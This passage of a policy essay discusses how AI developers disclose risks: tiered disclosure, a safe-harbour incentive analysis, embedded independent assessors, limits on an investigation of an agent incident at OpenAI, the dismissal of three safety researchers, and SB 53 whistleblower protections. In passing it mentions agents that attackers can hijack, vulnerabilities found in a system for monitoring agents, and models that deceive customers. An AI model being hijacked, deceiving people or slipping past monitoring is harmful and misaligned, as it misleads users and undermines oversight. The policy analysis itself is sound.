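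Jackson and colleagues call for "tiered disclosure", which gives different readers different amounts of detail. For an agent that hackers can hijack, the company could state on the public card how often attacks succeed, tell downstream developers which tools are most exposed, and show a working attack only to the government. This would ease concerns about security and, to some extent, competition. It would do less to ease concerns about lawsuits, since the company would still hold all the records. Companies may also move awkward results into the private tiers, as the EU's rules already allow them to do with most ordinary limitations.

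The strongest argument against a safe harbour is that companies may report dangers instead of fixing them. Suppose a fault will cause $10 million of harm and would cost $4 million to fix. A company would fix it if the chance of having to pay for the harm were above 40%. If publishing a warning gave the company complete immunity, it would publish the warning and leave the fault in place. The public would be better off with the fix unless the warning prevented more than 60% of the harm.

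If the chance of having to pay is only 20%, the company without immunity neither fixes the fault nor discloses it, so any useful warning it gives under immunity is an improvement. Immunity therefore does the most harm where liability already works well.

A narrower safe harbour could protect companies that disclose a fault from some penalties while leaving them liable for the harm it causes. For example, courts could refuse to treat a prompt, accurate disclosure as evidence of the conscious disregard that justifies punitive damages, while injured people could still sue for compensation. This would preserve most of the incentive to fix the fault and remove what may be the largest penalty for documenting it. The protection could also exclude faults that a company disclosed and then ignored for months. Research on apologies suggests that companies would still fear alerting people to their claims.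 In Ding's model, rewarding public reports of dangerous capabilities can also prompt rivals to speed up more often.

### Assessors inside the company

Unravelling stops partly because customers can't tell whether a silent developer has nothing to report. An outsider with access to its records might be able to tell. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's own offices. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. This suggests that assessors can find limitations a company hasn't tested for, as well as check what it has disclosed.

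The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack was more restricted. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, worked on site for six days and couldn't query the model involved. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not what OpenAI knew and when, which matters most for deciding whether it withheld anything.

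The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months. They would let the company redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. They acknowledge that developers may fear legal trouble from what assessors uncover, and suggest agreeing in advance how to handle court orders for the material. Their minimum programme covers companies' internal use of AI and whether models are aligned. An assessor following it might catch deception that also affects customers, but would probably not catch a model giving wrong doses in Thai.

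Assessors depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

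The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. The public accounts don't settle which side is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with an evaluator it invited in. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs over a misjudged message to an evaluator, they will probably say less, whatever the reason for these dismissals.

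SB 53 would offer limited help in such a dispute. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees it protects. A researcher who told METR about an ordinary failure would have to rely on other laws, or on whatever the company's agreement with METR allowed staff to say.
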